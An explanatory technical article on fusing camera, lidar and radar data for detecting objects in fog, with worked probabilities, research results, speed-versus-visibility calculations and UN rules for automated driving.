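Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of objects, and the car reacts if either one detects something. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of objects. If every failure comes from fog that blocks both sensors at once, the pair still misses 10%.

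Most real pairs fall in between. In the invented example below, 10% of the objects are in fog, and each sensor on its own misses 10% of all objects. Within each kind of weather, the sensors fail independently of each other.

| Share of objects missed | Clear air | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Lidar | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Radar | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar | 0.04% | 67% | 6.8% |
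| Camera and radar | 0.2% | 8.2% | 1% |

The radar misses five times as many objects as the lidar in clear air, but it complements the camera much better because fog doesn't affect the radar.

A second sensor can also add false alarms. If the sensors err independently and each wrongly reports an object in 2% of empty patches, a car that reacts to either sensor gets false alarms in almost 4% of them. Requiring both sensors to agree would cut false alarms to 0.04%, but the car would miss 19% of objects. Engineers therefore usually train a network to combine the sensor readings instead of using a fixed rule.

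### How an extra sensor can make detection worse

Combining sensors is called fusion. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and merges the results, while earlier fusion mixes the sensors' features inside one network. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) says that tightly coupled networks do best in clear weather but are brittle when one sensor degrades more than another, and that late fusion is more modular but discards useful detail.

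The brittleness comes from the training data. In clear air, a car that appears in the camera image nearly always appears in the lidar data too, so a network can learn to depend on both. Suppose it averages a camera score and a lidar score and reports an object when the average exceeds 0.6. A car in clear air scores 0.9 on both. In fog, the camera score falls to 0.8 and the lidar score falls to 0 because the lidar receives no echo. The average is 0.4, so the network misses a car that the camera alone would have found.

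When the lidar scan is empty, the camera image may still resemble those in the training data, but the network was never trained on the two together. This is a distribution shift in the relation between the sensors.

### The Seeing Through Fog network

To address this problem, Bijelic and colleagues designed a three-stage network that fuses data from a camera, a lidar, a radar and a gated camera.

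The network first converts all the data to the camera's point of view. Lidar points become an image that stores depth, height and echo strength. The radar scans only horizontally, so the network copies each reading up and down the image. Places without a measurement get a zero.

Each sensor then has its own branch of layers, which extracts features. The branches exchange features repeatedly, so what one sensor records can influence how the network processes data from the others. In ordinary late fusion, the branches would meet only just before the network draws its boxes.

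Finally, the network weights the features by how much each sensor is measuring at each place. It divides each sensor's image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and calculates the entropy of each, the measure the team also used to compare the sensors in the fog chamber:

$$\rho = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the patch's pixels with value $i$. A patch split evenly between two values has an entropy of 0.69, and a patch of 256 different values has 5.5. A small learned layer turns the entropy into multipliers between 0 and 1 for the sensors' features. A patch where the lidar recorded nothing has zero entropy, so it can have little influence.

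The team trained the network only on clear-weather frames recorded by day and night. During training, they randomly dropped sensor streams with a probability of 0.5 and set the entropy of a dropped stream to zero. The training therefore included missing sensor data but no fog.

They tested it on real roads and measured average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the scores for cars of moderate difficulty:

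| | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| All sensors, merged at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All sensors, merged at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| With feature exchange | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| With feature exchange and entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

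The two ordinary fusion networks scored slightly higher than the camera alone in clear air but 9 to 10 points lower in dense fog. The three additional sensors made the results worse in fog, probably because the networks still relied on a lidar that had lost most of its range.

The full network avoided this and had the highest score in all four conditions. Bijelic and colleagues emphasise its lead of nearly 10 points over the next-best feature-fusion variant in dense fog. But it beat the camera alone by only 3 points in dense fog, where the camera was marginally ahead for the easiest cars, compared with more than 9 points in the other three conditions. So in dense fog, the design mainly kept the degraded sensors from making the results worse.

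Exchanging features seems to have contributed more to the improvement in fog than the entropy weights did. For moderately difficult cars, the exchange added 2.3 points over late fusion in clear air and 8.8 in dense fog. The entropy weights added 5.3 points in clear air and 4.2 in dense fog, so they helped in both conditions but no more in fog. Each figure is based on a single score per network, so small differences are unreliable.

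The camera's score was higher in dense fog than in clear air, probably because the foggy scenes were easier, as in ACDC. The team points out that with fewer cars on the road, fewer are hidden behind one another.

### What radar added in simulated fog

Panwar and colleagues tested radar separately with FogDrive. They compared a camera-and-lidar detector with a version that adds a radar branch, training both on mixed fog densities and scoring them by mean average precision (mAP).

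| | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.655 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.663 |
| Gain | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

The gain from radar was smallest in dense fog, even though fog did not affect the simulated radar. If radar made up for what fog hides, the gain should have grown as the fog thickened. Panwar and colleagues conclude that the radar provided extra information in general and did not specifically help against fog.

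They give two likely reasons for the small gain. The radar faced forwards, and its field of view contained only 43% of the labelled vehicles within range. The simulator also doesn't model how strongly each object reflects radio waves, which many radar networks rely on.

The 0.01 improvement from adding radar is uncertain. The version with radar started from the trained camera-and-lidar detector and received 13 more rounds of training, which could account for part of the gain. If the experiment used the same 40 m limit as FogDrive's other 3D tests, it also excluded the distances where radar should help most.

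Another possible reason is that fusion networks depend too heavily on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion networks with eight kinds of disturbance to camera images and three to radar data. Even moderate disturbances to the camera images severely reduced performance, while those to the radar data reduced it much less. In fog, such a network could fail when its camera does, even if its radar still works.

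### Ignoring only the damaged part

Mud on a lens may hide one corner of the image and leave the rest clear, so switching off the whole camera would waste useful information. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-and-lidar system to estimate reliability separately for each part of the input (*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*).

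Their software damages clean training data and records the damage at each point as $M$, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The network also outputs a variance $V$, which is high where it considers its input unreliable. Training pushes this variance towards

$$\ln V_{\text{damaged}} = \ln V_{\text{clean}} + \alpha M$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the value for most outputs, a destroyed area should get about 20 times its clean variance. The system then multiplies the features there by $e^{-\eta V}$, where $\eta$ is a learned positive number. If $\eta$ were 0.3, features in an area with a variance of 1 would keep 74% of their strength, and those in an area with a variance of 20 would keep 0.25%.

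A second set of weights determines how much the camera and the lidar each contribute. Neither sensor's share can fall below 15%, so a badly damaged sensor can still affect the result.

The team tested the system on 36 simulated routes. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. TransFuser is an established network whose camera and lidar branches exchange features.

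| Driving score | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Reliability weights | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

A simpler system with a damaged camera and no lidar scored 18.4. Adding an undamaged lidar with equal weights gave a score of 14.7. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but the lidar clearly didn't make up for the damaged camera.

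The reliability weights helped in every case, though a score below 45 still means frequent failures. The tests used the same kinds of damage as the training, at partly different strengths. The damage included glare, mud, darkness and a loss of distant lidar points similar to that caused by rain or fog, but no fog in the camera images. The network barely responded to a change in colour balance, and when a sensor's signal was lost completely, it could no longer identify which areas were reliable.

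The shares of trust add up to 1, so they can show which sensor is better but not that both are bad. Tao and colleagues therefore added a separate output for the uncertainty of the planned path, which the car could use as a signal to slow down.

*RAF* (2026) applies a related idea to a camera, lidar and radar together. Earlier networks learned their weights only from detection errors, whereas RAF's training also marks the image regions that weather has damaged.

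### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's removal of radar is the best-known example of relying on cameras alone. One argument for it is cost, since every additional sensor needs parts, calibration, cleaning and computing power, and a cheaper system can go into more cars. But many ordinary cars already have radar for cruise control, and lidar prices have fallen sharply. The cost argument also concerns how much a manufacturer should pay for an improvement, not how well a car detects objects in fog.

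Supporters also argue that sensors conflict. If the radar detects an obstacle but the camera shows an open road, the software has to rely on one of them, and relying on the wrong one causes needless braking or a collision. The Seeing Through Fog results support this argument, because in dense fog the camera did better alone than with ordinary fusion.

However, the same experiment shows that a better fusion network can avoid the loss. Removing the radar ends the disagreement but doesn't show which sensor was right. A disagreement can be a useful warning that one sensor has failed, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* recommends monitoring whether the sensors agree.

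The third argument is that people drive by sight, so cameras with good enough software should be able to as well. This is persuasive in clear air, but not in fog as dense as Cerema's, where people looking at the camera images also missed pedestrians. Drivers who cope well in fog do so largely by slowing down.

The physical argument for using radar in fog is currently stronger than the experimental evidence, because these experiments have not yet shown a large gain in detection from adding it.

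### Driving within the visible distance

The operational design domain is the set of road, weather and light conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The UN rule on automated lane keeping includes weather in its definition, along with geography, time of day, traffic, infrastructure and speed (quoted by the French transport directorate, DGITM, 2022).

Designers can exclude dense fog from the operating domain or allow it at a lower speed. Either way, they need a boundary the car can measure, such as visibility below 100 m, because "no dense fog" doesn't specify where dense fog begins.

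A safe speed lets the car stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. Setting the stopping-distance formula used earlier equal to that distance $D$ and solving for the speed in km/h gives

$$s = 125f\left(\sqrt{\left(\frac{r}{3.6}\right)^2 + \frac{4D}{250f}} - \frac{r}{3.6}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reaction time in seconds and $f$ is the road friction. Suppose visibility is 50 m and the car reacts in one second. If it can detect a stationary obstacle at the full 50 m, it can drive at up to 74 km/h on a dry road ($f = 0.75$) and 48 km/h on a wet one ($f = 0.25$).

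Visibility is a generous estimate of the detection distance, because at 50 m only 5% of an object's contrast remains. The earlier estimate of a roof-mounted lidar's range in the same fog was about 17 m for an object as dark as dark clothing.

| Distance at which the car detects the obstacle | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 74 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 30 m | 53 km/h | 35 km/h |
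| 17 m | 36 km/h | 25 km/h |

A better sensor or detector allows a higher speed in the same fog. On a road too narrow for two cars to pass, each car would have to stop within half the visible distance. At 50 m visibility on a wet road, that lowers the limit from 48 to about 32 km/h.

Slowing down can also be dangerous, because a car doing 25 km/h on a motorway may be safe from what is ahead of it but could be hit from behind by a driver who hasn't slowed.

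### Handing over and stopping

If conditions leave the operational design domain, a car with a driver on standby can ask that person to take over. The driver sees the same fog, so the handover may bring better judgement but won't improve the view. A handover also takes time, and a car at 100 km/h covers 278 m in ten seconds, so it should start slowing before the driver responds.

A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so it has to continue at a safe speed or stop. Stopping in a traffic lane is risky in fog. A driver who approaches at 80 km/h and takes 2.5 seconds to react needs about 90 m to stop on a dry road and 158 m on a wet one, but may be able to see only 50 m ahead. Hazard lights help because they can be seen from farther away in fog than an unlit car, but stopping off the road is much safer.

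In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, lists the main duties. Within its operational design domain, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. A system that relies on a standby driver must check that the driver is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

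Under proposed guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this condition should end with the car fully stopped and the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. The requirements specify when a car must do this, but the manufacturer decides how, because the best manoeuvre depends on the situation and on what still works.

One part of the package, draft UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object in a notice of 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do.

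The new framework does not cover driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Those systems fall under a separate UN rule, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, which makes the driver responsible for supervising the system and its surroundings.

### Recognising the fog in time

A speed limit for fog does nothing until the car recognises the fog. One way to measure it is to compare similar objects at different distances. If two lane markings would differ equally from the road in clear air, fog reduces the nearer difference $C_1$ less than the farther one $C_2$, and the fog equation gives

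$$\beta = \frac{\ln(C_1/C_2)}{d_2-d_1}$$

Suppose the markings differ from the road by 55 brightness levels at 10 m and 16.5 levels at 30 m. Then $\beta$ is 0.06 per metre, and visibility is 50 m. The estimate works only if the markings are similar and the fog is fairly uniform. It also covers only the fog between the car and the markings, so it gives little warning of a fog bank farther ahead.

A car approaching such a fog bank at 100 km/h on a wet road needs about 123 m to brake to 48 km/h before entering. Allowing one second to react, it must detect the bank from at least 151 m away. If it needs ten seconds of readings to confirm the detection, that distance grows to about 400 m.

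A car that detects fog only on entering it takes about seven seconds to react and brake, and throughout that time it is going too fast to stop for a stationary vehicle that first becomes visible 50 m ahead. A fog bank may be visible from a distance by day, but on an unlit road at night the camera may not show it until the headlights reach it. A weather forecast or a warning from a car ahead could allow the car to slow down earlier, but would also slow some cars for fog that never appears.
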